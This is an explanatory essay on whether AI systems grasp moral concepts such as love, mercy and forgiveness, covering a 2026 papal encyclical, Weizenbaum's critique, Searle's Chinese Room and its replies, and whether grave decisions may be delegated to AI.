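# Whether AI systems grasp moral concepts such as love and forgiveness, and whether it matters for life-and-death decisions

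## The argument from missing understanding and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems recommend medical treatments, score criminal defendants for risk and propose targets to armies. Many people believe that no machine should make the final decision in such matters, and one of their most common reasons is that AI systems only process patterns in data. On this view, the systems produce sentences about love, mercy and forgiveness without understanding the words, and anything that lacks this understanding should not decide whether someone lives, dies or goes to prison. The argument involves a question in the philosophy of mind about what understanding requires, and a question in ethics about what is required of whoever makes a decision over a life. Religious leaders and computer scientists with no religious purpose have both made this argument.

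### The encyclical of May 2026

Pope Leo XIV discusses AI at length in *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), an encyclical, or letter of papal teaching. In paragraph 99 he grants that AI systems often surpass people in speed and computing capacity, but says they have no experiences and no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not mature through relationships. He writes that they "do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean". He adds that they have no moral conscience and do not understand what they produce. He describes what developers call learning as a statistical adaptation to data and feedback, quite unlike how a person grows through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity.

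Paragraph 102 applies this to decisions about jobs, credit, public services and even reputations. Leo warns that institutions may hand these decisions entirely to automated systems, which know nothing of compassion, mercy or forgiveness, or of the hope that people can change. He draws his strictest conclusion in paragraph 198, in a passage on war. He writes that moral judgment involves conscience, personal responsibility and the recognition of the other as a person, and that nobody can reduce it to calculation. He concludes that it is not permissible to entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems.

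In the same paragraph, Leo concedes that it remains important to instil values and sound judgment in AI systems as far as possible, so that they can set appropriate boundaries and help people listen to their own consciences. It is unclear how anyone could instil sound judgment in a system that does not understand what it produces, but he is probably referring to conduct. Developers can train a system to refuse to help with cruelty, for example, whether or not it understands what cruelty is. If so, he accepts that a system without understanding may behave tolerably well and still forbids the delegation, which means his ban cannot rest on bad behaviour alone.

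His certainty that the systems understand nothing of what they produce is also slightly at odds with paragraph 98. There he writes that everybody, designers included, has only a limited understanding of how AI systems work, that the systems' internal representations remain unknown, and that any statement about AI may soon be out of date. He bases his certainty in paragraph 99 on what the systems plainly lack, such as a body and a life among other people, and not on looking inside them. This requires the further assumption that nothing can understand love or responsibility without these, which may well be true, but the encyclical offers little argument for it.

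Leo returned to the subject on 30 October 2026, when he spoke to AI researchers at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, organised the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, according to the Associated Press article *Pope says most urgent challenge facing AI race is need for institutional ethical framework*. Leo repeated the sentence about knowing from within, as Arab News reported in *Pope warns AI agents are 'tools, not persons'*. He also rejected proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood, because these would obscure human responsibility and leave the injured facing "a faceless entity". He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always be subject to human oversight. This covers more than paragraph 198 because it includes freedom as well as life. The worry about a faceless entity is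 a separate reason for caution, which a person can share without holding any view on whether machines understand love.

### Weizenbaum's secular version

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had made much the same case fifty years earlier in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the mid-1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations and, in its best-known form, imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence, matched the sentence to a template and rearranged it into a reply. A user who typed that she was unhappy might be asked whether coming here would help her not to be unhappy. Weizenbaum knew that the program did nothing more than this, and people's reactions to it disturbed him. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in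 private. Some psychiatrists thought it could be the beginning of automatic therapy.

He argued in the book that human understanding grows out of having a body, having been a helpless child and needing other people. He allowed that a program might one day correctly represent a sentence in which one person invites another to dinner. But he found it hard to see how the program could understand the same sentence as expressing a shy young man's longing for love, though he admitted that this didn't prove it impossible. He set no limit on how intelligent a machine might become, but he thought its intelligence would still be alien to human concerns.

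Weizenbaum wrote that people ought not to give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them, including the work of judges and psychiatrists. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had asked what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer, and he thought the answer was nothing. Weizenbaum thought that even asking this question showed something was badly wrong. He replied that a computer might reach the correct verdict in some cases, but always on a basis that no human being should be willing to accept. McCarthy responded with a hostile review, *An Unreasonable Book*.

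Weizenbaum's objection therefore applies even to a machine that gets the answer right. This makes it broader than a complaint about errors, and harder to defend, because a person on trial may reasonably care more about getting a just sentence than about where it came from. His evidence is also less applicable today than his ethical argument. He wrote ELIZA's rules himself and could check that none of them had anything to do with unhappiness, but nobody can check a modern system that way.

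### Two premises and a conclusion

Stripped of what is particular to Leo or to Weizenbaum, the argument has this form:

1. Delegation premise: people may entrust a grave decision only to a decider who grasps the moral concepts at stake in it.
2. Grasp premise: AI systems do not grasp the moral concepts at stake in grave decisions.
3. Conclusion, the ban on delegation: people may not entrust grave decisions to AI systems.

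Grave, or high-stakes, decisions are those that end or endanger a life, take away someone's liberty, or cannot be reversed. Many of the decisions in paragraph 102, such as those about credit, fall outside this definition, so Leo's concern is broader than the argument above.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the ban. Someone who rejects a premise can still accept the ban for other reasons. Leo's paragraph 198 already gives some, such as personal responsibility, which is a separate matter from grasping a concept. *Perché una macchina non può decidere su una vita umana* ("Why a machine cannot decide over a human life"), a 2026 commentary on the October address in the Italian Catholic daily Avvenire, gives a religious reason. It starts from Genesis, where God entrusts human life to human beings, the only creatures who bear his image. A machine that understood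 mercy perfectly would still not bear that image, so this reason would support the ban even if the grasp premise were false.

The delegation premise states only a necessary condition. A vindictive judge may understand mercy and refuse it every time, and the premise doesn't imply that such a judge is fit to pass sentence. The delegation premise is also a moral claim, so no experiment on AI systems could confirm or refute it by itself. The grasp premise is at least partly a factual claim, and it has a temporary and a permanent version. If today's systems merely happen not to grasp mercy, the ban lasts until a later system does, but it is permanent if nothing without a body and a human life could ever grasp mercy. Leo's list of what AI systems lack suggests the permanent version, though his warning that statements about AI quickly go out of date fits the temporary one better.

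One can support the grasp premise in two ways. The broader argument is that AI systems understand nothing, whether mercy or the rules of chess, so their failure with moral concepts is just one case of a general failure. The narrower argument is that a system may understand chess or contract law, but moral concepts require something more, which it lacks. Leo makes both arguments within a few lines. His claim that the systems do not understand what they produce is general, while his remark about knowing from within concerns love, work, friendship and responsibility.

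The difference matters because different evidence bears on each claim. If a system finds the flaw in an unfamiliar mathematical proof and explains how to repair it, that is some evidence against the claim that it understands nothing, but not against the narrower claim that it does not grasp moral concepts. Likewise, showing that a system confuses mercy with leniency does not show that it understands nothing. A defender of the argument can give up the sweeping claim and keep the grasp premise, which is perhaps why the narrower claim deserves more attention than it usually gets.

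### Concepts, moral concepts and intentionality

A concept is what a thinker uses to think of things as belonging to a kind, such as promises or betrayals. Philosophers disagree about whether concepts are representations in the mind, abilities, or abstract objects that different minds can share. This report can mostly set that dispute aside, because all sides recognise the signs that somebody has a concept. A person with the concept of a promise can tell a promise from a forecast ("I'll probably come"), knows that a promise binds the one who makes it, and can draw conclusions from the fact that someone has promised.

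Knowing a word is different from having the concept it expresses. A parrot that squawks "sorry" has no concept of apology, while a small child may understand what it is for a friend to betray her years before she learns the word "betrayal". Two people can also share a concept and disagree about how it applies. If a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue over whether a sentence is merciful, both need the concept of mercy, or they would not be disagreeing about the same thing. So a system's disagreement with a given person about a hard case does not by itself show that the system lacks the concept.

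Moral concepts are those people use to judge or guide conduct and character. Some are general, such as wrong. Others are more specific, such as cruel or merciful, and many of these both describe and evaluate. Philosophers call them thick concepts. Calling a guard cruel, for example, describes how he treats prisoners and condemns him for it. Grasping such a concept could mean anything from using the word correctly to having experienced what it names, and whether the grasp premise is true may depend on which meaning is used.

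The sweeping support for the grasp premise usually relies on the notion of intentionality, the philosophical term for the property of being about something. A belief about Paris has this property, and so does a hope for peace. The term has no special connection with intending to do things. Philosophers distinguish between derived and original intentionality. The written word "Paris" is about the city only because readers and writers take it that way, so its intentionality is derived. A person's thought about Paris seems to need no reader, and on the usual view its intentionality is original.

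When people object that a language model only shuffles symbols, they often mean that its output has only derived intentionality. The sentence "mercy tempers justice" on a screen would then be about mercy only because people read it that way, as with a printed sentence, and nothing in the machine would be about mercy. Since a concept must be a concept of something, a machine with no original intentionality would have no concepts, moral or otherwise. The most famous attempt to show that running a program can never supply original intentionality is John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he cannot read.

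### How a language model produces text

How plausible this is depends partly on what the machines do. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text and then usually train further on feedback. The network consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input.

Developers begin by collecting an enormous quantity of text and cutting it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. They give the network a stretch of text, and the network turns each token into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through many layers of arithmetic, in which the numbers for one word change in the light of the words before it. At the end it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Take the text "She forgave him because". An invented set of probabilities for the next word might look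 like this:

| Next word | Probability |
|---|---|
| he | 0.34 |
| she | 0.27 |
| it | 0.07 |
| of | 0.05 |
| forgiveness | 0.02 |
| all other words together | 0.25 |

During training, the developers know which word came next in the original text. Suppose it was "she", and the network gave "she" a probability of 0.27. A standard measure of the network's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the right word, here −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. A probability of 1 would have made the error zero. An automatic procedure calculates how a tiny change in each weight would affect the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it. Afterwards, the network might give "she" a probability of 0.28 in the same place, which would lower the error to about 1.27. The developers repeat this over trillions of tokens.

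The resulting model can continue any text but is not yet a helpful assistant. So developers train it again, on examples of good answers and people's ratings of its answers, or on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The same kind of weight adjustment then makes well-rated or correct answers more likely.

To produce text, the finished model computes probabilities for the next token, and a program picks a token according to them. The pick often involves some randomness, so the same question can receive different answers. The program adds the token to the text, and the model repeats the computation on the longer text. If the program picked "she", the model computes probabilities for what follows "She forgave him because she", and "loved" or "knew" will get far higher probabilities than "triangle". The model writes a long answer on the ethics of forgiveness in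 this way, one token at a time. Many recent models use the same method to produce a long stretch of working before the answer that the user reads.

Nobody at any step writes down a definition of forgiveness or a rule for when to forgive. On this point, Leo is right in paragraph 98 that developers cultivate these systems more than they build them, and that the learning is statistical. But "it only predicts the next word" describes the task that developers set and leaves open how the network comes to do it well. After "She forgave him because he", a good model will give "had apologised" a higher probability than "had never done her any harm", so its weights must somehow encode that forgiving presupposes a wrong. Some readers will call that the beginnings of a concept, and others will call it a fact about which words tend to appear together. Both groups can accept this account of the mechanism,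 so the mechanism alone does not settle who is right.

Much of the AI used in grave decisions does not use moral language. A formula that estimates a defendant's risk of rearrest from age and past convictions contains nothing that could be a concept of mercy, and an image classifier that marks vehicles in drone footage has no concept of innocence. The premise that AI does not grasp moral concepts is clearly true of such systems. Whether it is true of language models is a serious question, because they use moral words, give reasons with them and apply them to new cases.

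### What grasping a concept is not

In paragraph 99, Leo does not distinguish between experience, conscience, responsibility and understanding, which is common in conversation. But they are different, and a system might have one without another.

To be conscious is to have experiences. A creature can be conscious without having a particular moral concept, as when a newborn baby feels pain but has no concept of cruelty. A person can also keep a concept while temporarily unconscious, as an adult in dreamless sleep still has the concept of a promise. These cases do not show that something that has never had any experience could grasp love. If love must be known from within, it could not, but that claim needs its own argument.

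A moral agent is someone who can act rightly or wrongly and can answer for it. This plausibly requires grasping moral concepts, but it also seems to require some control over what one does, and perhaps the capacity to care about being blamed. An AI system could conceivably apply the concept of cruelty very accurately without being something that anyone could sensibly punish or forgive.

Deserving moral consideration is a separate idea, which means that a being's interests count for their own sake. Dogs and infants deserve consideration though they grasp few or no moral concepts, so a finding about whether AI systems grasp mercy would not by itself show whether they deserve kindness or can be wronged. Legal personhood, which Leo opposed in October, is separate from all of these, since companies have it and nobody supposes that they feel joy.

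### Deciding and advising

The ban on delegation applies to AI systems that decide. A system decides, in the sense used here, when it settles a question that people left open and its answer takes effect unless somebody steps in. It advises when nothing happens until a person has considered the answer and acted on it. Acting without a human in the moment is not enough to count as deciding. An implanted defibrillator shocks a failing heart without anyone approving it at the time, but it hardly decides that the patient should live, because the patient and the cardiologist settled that when they chose the implant.

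In practice, the line between advising and deciding blurs quickly. Weizenbaum wrote that officers in the Vietnam War who did not understand their computers relied on them so heavily that the machines in effect chose which hamlets to bomb, though formally the computers only advised. The Avvenire commentary raises a similar worry about medicine. It describes algorithms that analyse an intensive-care patient's vital signs and history and indicate who should go without further treatment. That advice becomes a decision in effect on a ward where nobody has the time or the confidence to overrule it. Leo seems aware of this, since in paragraph 103 he writes of entrusting an algorithm "in practice" with the power to select who is worthy.

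His own wording of the remedy is less definite. Paragraph 200 of the Vatican's encyclical requires human control over the decision to use lethal force. In October, according to Arab News's English version, he asked for human oversight. The Italian version has *controllo*, which can mean either control or oversight. A person who oversees a system may only watch it decide, with the power to stop it. That would satisfy a demand for oversight, but the system would still be making the decision, which would violate the delegation premise if the system does not grasp what is at stake.

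The delegation premise permits an AI with no grasp of mercy to give advice, so long as a person who does grasp it makes the decision. Similarly, a doctor who consults a medical textbook before withdrawing treatment has delegated nothing to the book, which understands nothing, provided that she weighs what she reads. But the premise counts against an official who signs whatever the AI recommends. He may know exactly what mercy is, but he has not used that knowledge, so the prisoner is no better off than if he had none.

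## Searle's Chinese Room and the replies to it

John Searle (1932–2025), a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, devised the Chinese Room argument. If the argument works, the grasp premise follows without a separate argument about mercy.

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, receives it burnt to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether the man ate the hamburger, the program would answer no, although the story doesn't say so. It could infer this because the programmers had given it a "script", which contained information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some AI researchers claimed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle (1980) called their view strong AI and argued against it in *Minds, brains, and programs*. Strong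 AI holds that a computer running the right program has a mind, and that nothing else about the computer matters. Searle did not object to weak AI, which uses computers only as tools for studying the mind.

### A letter arrives in the room

Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room. He knows no Chinese, and the characters look like meaningless squiggles to him. People outside pass in sheets of Chinese writing. He follows a rule book, written in English, for matching characters with other characters purely by their shapes, and passes the resulting sheets back out. He doesn't know that the people outside call the incoming sheets questions, the outgoing sheets answers and the rule book a program. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.

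Searle's stories were about restaurants, but the room could receive any kind of letter. Suppose a woman writes in Chinese that her brother emptied their mother's savings account ten years ago. He has now repaid part of the money and asked to see her, and she wants to know whether to forgive him. The man in the room looks up the shapes, copies out a few hundred characters and pushes them through the slot. The woman reads that forgiving her brother would not mean denying that he did wrong, that she need not trust him with money again, and that she could first find out whether he is sorry or merely lonely. This is sensible advice, but the man doesn't know that he has given any, or what her letter was about.

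Searle concludes that a computer running the same program would not understand the letter either, since it has nothing he lacks in the room. He accepts that understanding comes in degrees, and says he understands French better than German. But he thinks the computer's understanding is zero, like that of a car or an adding machine.

### The narrow argument

The argument against Strong AI is short. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, it runs roughly as follows:

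1. If Strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, Strong AI is false.

The words "any system" matter because supporters of Strong AI think that the mind is a program and that the hardware is irrelevant. They therefore cannot object that a man with a rule book is the wrong sort of computer. A single system that runs the program without understanding would refute them, and the thought experiment is meant to describe one.

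Searle concludes only that running a program does not guarantee understanding, which is a weaker claim than many people assume. Some things that run programs could still understand a great deal, and Searle thought that human brains were an example. In *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, Searle (1990) says that he has not tried to prove that a computer cannot think. To conclude that the AI system in a hospital or a court understands nothing, one must also assume that its computer has no other feature that could produce understanding. That assumption may well be true, since hardly anybody thinks that silicon chips understand things by themselves.

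### Whether something other than the man understands

The most common objection is the systems reply. Its defenders agree that the man does not understand the letter, but they deny that this shows the system running the program does not understand it. They say that the man is only one part of that system, much as a processor is one part of a computer, and that the whole system of man, rule book and notes does understand the letter.

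Searle answers that the man could memorise the whole rule book and do all the work in his head. He could then leave the room, meet the woman in a park, read her letter and write the same reply without knowing that she has a brother. The whole system would be inside him, so if he doesn't understand, the system doesn't either. Searle also finds it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could jointly understand what the man does not. If the right inputs, outputs and program were enough for understanding, he argues, we would have to say that the stomach understands, because at some level of description it processes information too.

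Searle's point about the stomach seems the weaker of the two. Defenders of the systems reply never said that all information processing is understanding, and a stomach, unlike the room, cannot hold a conversation. His point about memorising the rules is harder to answer, but critics have found a gap in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though most of us could not solve them ourselves. Something inside a person can therefore have an ability that the person lacks. The philosophers Ned Block and David Cole compare the man who has memorised the rules to a case of multiple personality, with an English speaker and a Chinese speaker in one head.

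Searle had anticipated something like this. He replied that the English part of him knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that one squiggle follows another. But the two sides disagree about whether that is all the Chinese part knows. He also accused his opponents of begging the question by insisting that the system must understand. This is fair against anyone who offers the systems reply as proof that it does. But since Searle claims to have refuted Strong AI, his critics only have to show that his argument leaves open whether the system understands.

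Proponents of the virtual mind reply reject the same step, but they suggest that what understands Chinese may be a mind created by the running program. This mind would be distinct from both the man and the whole system, just as a character in a video game is distinct from the console. Cole supports this by imagining a longer conversation, in which the woman writes back and asks whether her correspondent has ever forgiven anyone. The letter she receives describes a sister, a quarrel over a wedding and a reconciliation years later. The man in the room has no sister, and he hasn't spoken to his own brother since 1974. His memories, beliefs and grudges have no influence on what the letter says. Cole infers that if anybody here understands Chinese, it isn't the man, so the man's ignorance doesn't show whether anybody does.

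The physicist Roger Penrose, who sympathises with Searle, finds this very implausible. He imagines the steps being shared out among the people of India, and doubts that this would produce a disembodied understanding that didn't affect anyone's consciousness. Cole's argument doesn't show that there is a virtual mind. When a novelist writes moving letters from a fictional woman with a sister, the novelist understands them, but nobody thinks the woman does. In the Chinese Room, the nearest equivalent to the novelist is whoever wrote the rules, so it may matter whether anyone wrote them.

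These two replies seem enough to show that the narrow argument is not a proof. The man's ignorance of Chinese shows that the system lacks understanding only if we already have some other reason to think that nothing else in the room could understand the language.

### Robots and simulated brains

Other critics agree that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but think this is because of how Searle set it up. According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because it is cut off from the world. If the computer were put in a robot with cameras and arms and allowed to learn as a child does, supporters argue, it would come to know what its words mean. They accept that a program alone is not enough for understanding, but think a computer that also perceives and acts could understand.

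Searle observed that the robot reply abandons Strong AI, since it makes understanding depend on something besides the program. He also thought the robot would understand no more than the room did. He imagined himself inside the robot's head, receiving some symbols from its camera and sending out others that move its arms, without being told where the symbols come from or what they do. If a brother comes to his sister's door with flowers and the robot lets him in, Searle has only handled another batch of symbols.

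Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who helped to develop the theory that thinking is computation, replied that Searle had tested only one very odd connection between symbols and the world, which ran through a man who did not know what he was doing. It doesn't follow that every connection would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were the right ones. The answer might also differ between concepts. A camera can pick out a hamburger, but a picture of a brother and sister embracing does not show whether she has forgiven him. A robot would probably need a history of dealings with people to connect that word with anything. (Theories of how words come to refer at all, including words learned only from text, are a subject of their own.)

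The brain simulator reply instead changes the program to one that reproduces every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker as she reads the letter. Defenders argue that if this activity is enough for her to understand the letter, the same pattern is surely enough in a computer. They conclude that understanding must take place somewhere whenever this program runs.

Searle responds by imagining that the man operates a network of water pipes and valves, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The man turns the valves as the rule book directs, and the right Chinese characters come out at the end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, because the pipes copy only the formal pattern of the neurons' firing and leave out what the brain's chemistry does.

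The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the man's ignorance no longer matters much in the water-pipe version, because he only operates valves. The argument now depends on our feeling that water pipes could not understand anything. Gottfried Leibniz appealed to a similar feeling three centuries ago, when he imagined walking through a thinking machine as large as a mill and finding only parts that push one another. But a visitor to an enlarged brain would find only cells passing chemicals to one another, and brains do understand, so the feeling is a poor guide to whether something understands.

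The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle from the opposite direction. Suppose surgeons replace the woman's brain cells one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old cells did. She goes on talking about her brother just as before, but if Searle is right, at some point she stops meaning anything by it. Searle could reply that a gradual loss is still a loss, as with baldness. Even so, at some stage she would only half mean what she said, and neither she nor anyone else would have noticed a change.

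### Behaviour and the lookup table

The other minds reply is an objection to Searle's standard of evidence rather than to a particular step in his argument. We judge whether other people understand Chinese by what they say and do. If the room does equally well, then to be consistent we must say that it understands too. If the woman had received the same advice from her priest, she might never have doubted that he understood her letter.

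Searle dismissed the other minds reply in a few lines. He said the issue is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. It can't be just computation and output, because these can occur without understanding. This answer assumes that the thought experiment succeeds, so it won't persuade anyone who accepts the systems reply. Critics also ask how understanding could have evolved if a creature without it could behave in the same way, since natural selection works on behaviour. Searle could reply that evolution happened to produce the behaviour through brains that understand.

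One can reject Searle's argument and still deny that behaviour settles whether a system understands. Block pressed the systems reply against Searle, but in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) he also defends psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing behind it. To support this view, he describes a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies.

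The programmers write down every sensible conversation of up to, say, an hour. When a message comes in, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The stored conversations include the letter about the brother, a good answer to it, every reasonable reply the woman might send, and a good answer to each reply. The machine never works out that a person who forgives must think somebody has wronged her. Any intelligence in its answers belongs to the programmers.

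Nobody could build such a machine. If a letter has 200 characters, each chosen from 3,000, there are 3,000²⁰⁰ possible letters, or about 10⁶⁹⁵. Most are gibberish, but even if only ten characters could sensibly come next at each point, 10²⁰⁰ letters would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he wanted to show that what a system would say in every situation doesn't determine whether it is intelligent.

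*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later article, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner processes, shows this. If so, a good enough conversational test could detect this lack. Yet within the time limit, the machine gives only answers a sensible person might give, so it is hard to see what the examiner should look for.

Unlike Searle, Block allows that some programs could understand while others don't. A program that kept track of the brother, the theft and the repayment, and derived its advice from the relations between them, would be a much better candidate for understanding than the table, even if both sent the woman identical letters. So someone who thinks Searle is wrong about programs in general still has a reason to care what happens inside a given AI system.

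### From syntax to meaning

Searle also has a broader argument, which he set out in 1990 and which does not mention a room:

1. Programs are purely syntactic, which means that they specify operations on symbols by the symbols' form alone.
2. Minds have semantic contents, which means that thoughts are about things.
3. Syntax neither amounts to semantics nor guarantees it.
4. Therefore, running a program neither amounts to having a mind nor guarantees one.

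The woman can think about her brother, a particular man, while the program only applies rules to the shape of the character for "brother". Searle takes the Chinese Room to show that no amount of manipulating symbols by their shape amounts to thinking about what they stand for.

In *Could a Machine Think?*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) object that Searle's premise, that syntax is not sufficient for semantics, nearly assumes his conclusion. They agree that the room doesn't understand Chinese but deny that this proves a general principle. They imagine a man who waves a magnet in a dark room shortly after Maxwell proposed, in 1864, that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The magnet produces such waves, but the room stays dark, so the man concludes that electromagnetic forces can never amount to light. He is wrong, because the room is dark only because he is moving the magnet about 10¹⁵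 times too slowly. Similarly, our failure to see any meaning in a man shuffling paper might reflect only how little we know about meaning.

Searle replied that the cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical powers that scientists could investigate, while symbols as such have none, apart from bringing about the next step of the program. He regarded the claim about syntax as a logical truth and illustrated it with another story. Suppose the man gets bored and treats the Chinese characters as moves in a game of chess, while a passer-by looks through the window and reads them as predictions about the stock market. The same shuffling fits every interpretation, so nothing in the shuffling itself determines whether the characters are about a brother, a chess piece or the stock market.

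The usual answer is that a running program is more than a set of symbols, because the computer running it is a physical machine whose states cause one another. The philosopher David Chalmers made this point with a parody of Searle's argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle would say that the ingredients make the cake crumbly, whereas according to Strong AI the ingredients are irrelevant. His opponents think the right ingredient is causal organisation, which the program determines and which many different materials can have. This idea is central to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. Neither side has refuted the other here, and which one seems right depends largely on whether one already finds functionalism plausible.

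### Original and derived intentionality

The chess story relies on the distinction between original and derived intentionality. For Searle, the characters that leave the room have only derived intentionality, which comes from the woman and the people who wrote the rules. He came to believe that a state with original intentionality, such as the woman's own thought of her brother, must be at least potentially conscious. He later described the Chinese Room as showing that programs are not enough for consciousness either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this, since it was about understanding. One could hold that a program understands Chinese without having any experiences.

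Daniel Dennett, a philosopher and persistent critic of Searle, denied that there is any original intentionality. He thought that when we say the woman believes her brother is sorry, we are using a way of talking that helps us to predict what she will do, and that we can legitimately talk about a machine in the same way if it helps us to predict what the machine will do. This would give the woman and the room the same status. But this is hard to accept, because her thought seems to be about her brother whether or not anybody wants to predict what she will do.

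A less drastic response is that aboutness can exist without an interpreter or consciousness. A photograph of Alan Turing is a photograph of Turing even if everyone who sees it takes him for somebody else, because light from Turing produced it. Fred Dretske developed this idea into the theory that a state gets its content from the information it carries and from the right history of natural selection or learning. His theory excludes adding machines, and it would exclude an exact copy of the woman created by chance when lightning struck a swamp. But it seems to include artificial systems that acquire their states by learning, which is awkward for anyone who treats machines as the obvious case of merely derived intentionality.

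### The causal powers of brains

Searle gives a biological explanation of what he has when he reads English and lacks when he handles Chinese. He holds that brain processes cause mental states and that mental states are features of the brain, much as digestion is something a stomach does, a position he called biological naturalism. One of his examples is thirst, at least some kinds of which occur when angiotensin II makes certain neurons fire in the hypothalamus. Searle says a computer could simulate this process, including every synapse involved, but the simulation would no more be thirsty than a simulated stomach would digest a pizza.

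Searle did not believe in an immaterial soul. He thought that Martians with a different chemistry might have minds, and that a silicon machine might too, if it had causal powers equal to those of the brain. He regarded this as a question for science, and ruled out only that a machine could acquire these powers just by running a program.

Churchland and Churchland ask which powers he means, since an artificial mind wouldn't need all of a brain's powers, such as the power to smell bad when it rots. If the relevant powers lie in how brain cells affect one another, a machine with the same pattern of effects might have them, and perhaps a computer could be such a machine. Searle's comparison with simulated storms doesn't settle this, because we don't know whether understanding is more like wetness or more like pumping. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, but an artificial heart does pump blood,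 and the room produces real advice that the woman can follow. Searle conceded that science knew little about how brains produce mental states, so it is hard to be as sure as he was about what could not produce them.

### From rule books to trained networks

Nobody writes a language model's rules by hand, the way Schank's programmers wrote their scripts. Searle considered neural networks in 1990, when they were small and new, and thought they made no difference to his argument. He imagined a Chinese gym full of men who speak only English, each doing the work of one unit in a network. Together they answer Chinese questions correctly, but none of them understands a word of Chinese. He added that one man could do all the calculations in sequence, so the original Chinese room argument also applies to neural networks.

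This is correct as a point about computation, and it applies to today's models. The man could do a model's arithmetic himself if his rule book contained the weights and he had enough paper. A model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one per second, a single token would take him more than 6,000 years, and a 300-token reply to the woman's letter would take almost two million. In *Syntax, Semantics, Soul* (Catholic World Report, 2026), Robert Kurland draws Searle's conclusion and writes that a model's billions of parameters are still only a rule book.

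Churchland and Churchland answered that no single neuron understands English either, although a whole brain does. They calculated that a fair simulation of a brain would need 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths. They thought that if somebody did assemble such a gym and connected everyone in the right way, we should presume that it could think. They also claimed that even if Searle's argument is sound, it does not apply to networks, because a network transforms lists of numbers and does not manipulate symbols according to rules. This last claim needs more argument for a network on a digital computer, which follows exact rules of arithmetic.

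The reply still has some force, however. In the original room, the man handles the very characters that mean "brother" and "forgive", and finds no meaning in them. In the modern version, he spends nearly all his time multiplying numbers that don't stand for particular words. If the system has any grasp of forgiveness, it would lie in patterns across billions of these numbers, and he would not find it by looking at them one by one. A surgeon who examined the woman's neurons one by one would not find any thought of her brother either. So the logic of Searle's argument applies to networks as well as to rule books, but we should give less weight to the man's failure to find any meaning.

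Training also makes it less clear where the meaning comes from. Searle wrote that any intentionality a computer seems to have is really in the minds of its programmers and users. That fits Schank's program, whose programmers put their own knowledge of restaurants into it, but a language model's developers never told it that forgiving presupposes a wrong. The understanding is also hard to credit to the millions of people who wrote the text it learned from. None of them had this woman's brother in mind, so they did not write her reply in the way that the programmers of Block's machine would have. Nor can the model be a lookup table, since even a trillion weights are far too few to store replies to 10²⁰⁰ letters. It must somehow compute its answers to new letters, and finding out how requires research on the insides of such models.

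A model's own answer about whether it understands language is not good evidence either way, because these models learn from text that includes decades of debate about Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that ChatGPT, asked in 2024 whether it understood English words, answered that it did. Under further questioning, it agreed that Searle's argument applied to it and that it did not truly understand meaning. The encyclopedia treats the contradiction as a sign of how far such systems still had to go, though a later model may be more consistent.

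### Hamburger and forgiveness

If Searle is right despite these objections, his argument applies to love, mercy and forgiveness just as it does to every other concept. The man in the room doesn't know what the characters for "forgive" or "hamburger" mean. Searle wrote that for a computer, love and pain are "neither harder nor easier than cognition or anything else". In 1990 he complained about people who think that a computer might understand Chinese and numbers but could never fall in love. In his view, a computer that prints "4" as the sum of 2 and 2 doesn't even know that "4" means 4.

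Anyone who uses Searle's argument to show that AI systems do not grasp moral concepts must also accept that they grasp no other concepts. A person who believes that AI systems understand mathematics but not mercy therefore cannot use his argument. Pope Leo's remark about knowing love from within would add nothing to it, because the system would lack every concept, including those that require no particular experience of life.

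The argument also assumes that the system performs perfectly. The woman's letter from the room is as wise as any a native speaker might have sent, and a ruling on a prisoner's plea for mercy could be just as good. Like Weizenbaum's objection, Searle's would therefore apply even to a machine that decides well, and no test of its decisions could reveal that it lacks understanding. The ban would be permanent for anything that merely runs a program, but it would not cover an artificial brain with the right causal powers.

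If Searle is wrong, AI systems might understand hamburgers and still not grasp forgiveness. But John Haugeland, a philosopher who rejected Searle's argument, held that genuine understanding of anything requires a kind of commitment in how one lives, which he identified with love. If he was right, a machine that could not love could not genuinely understand anything, including hamburgers.

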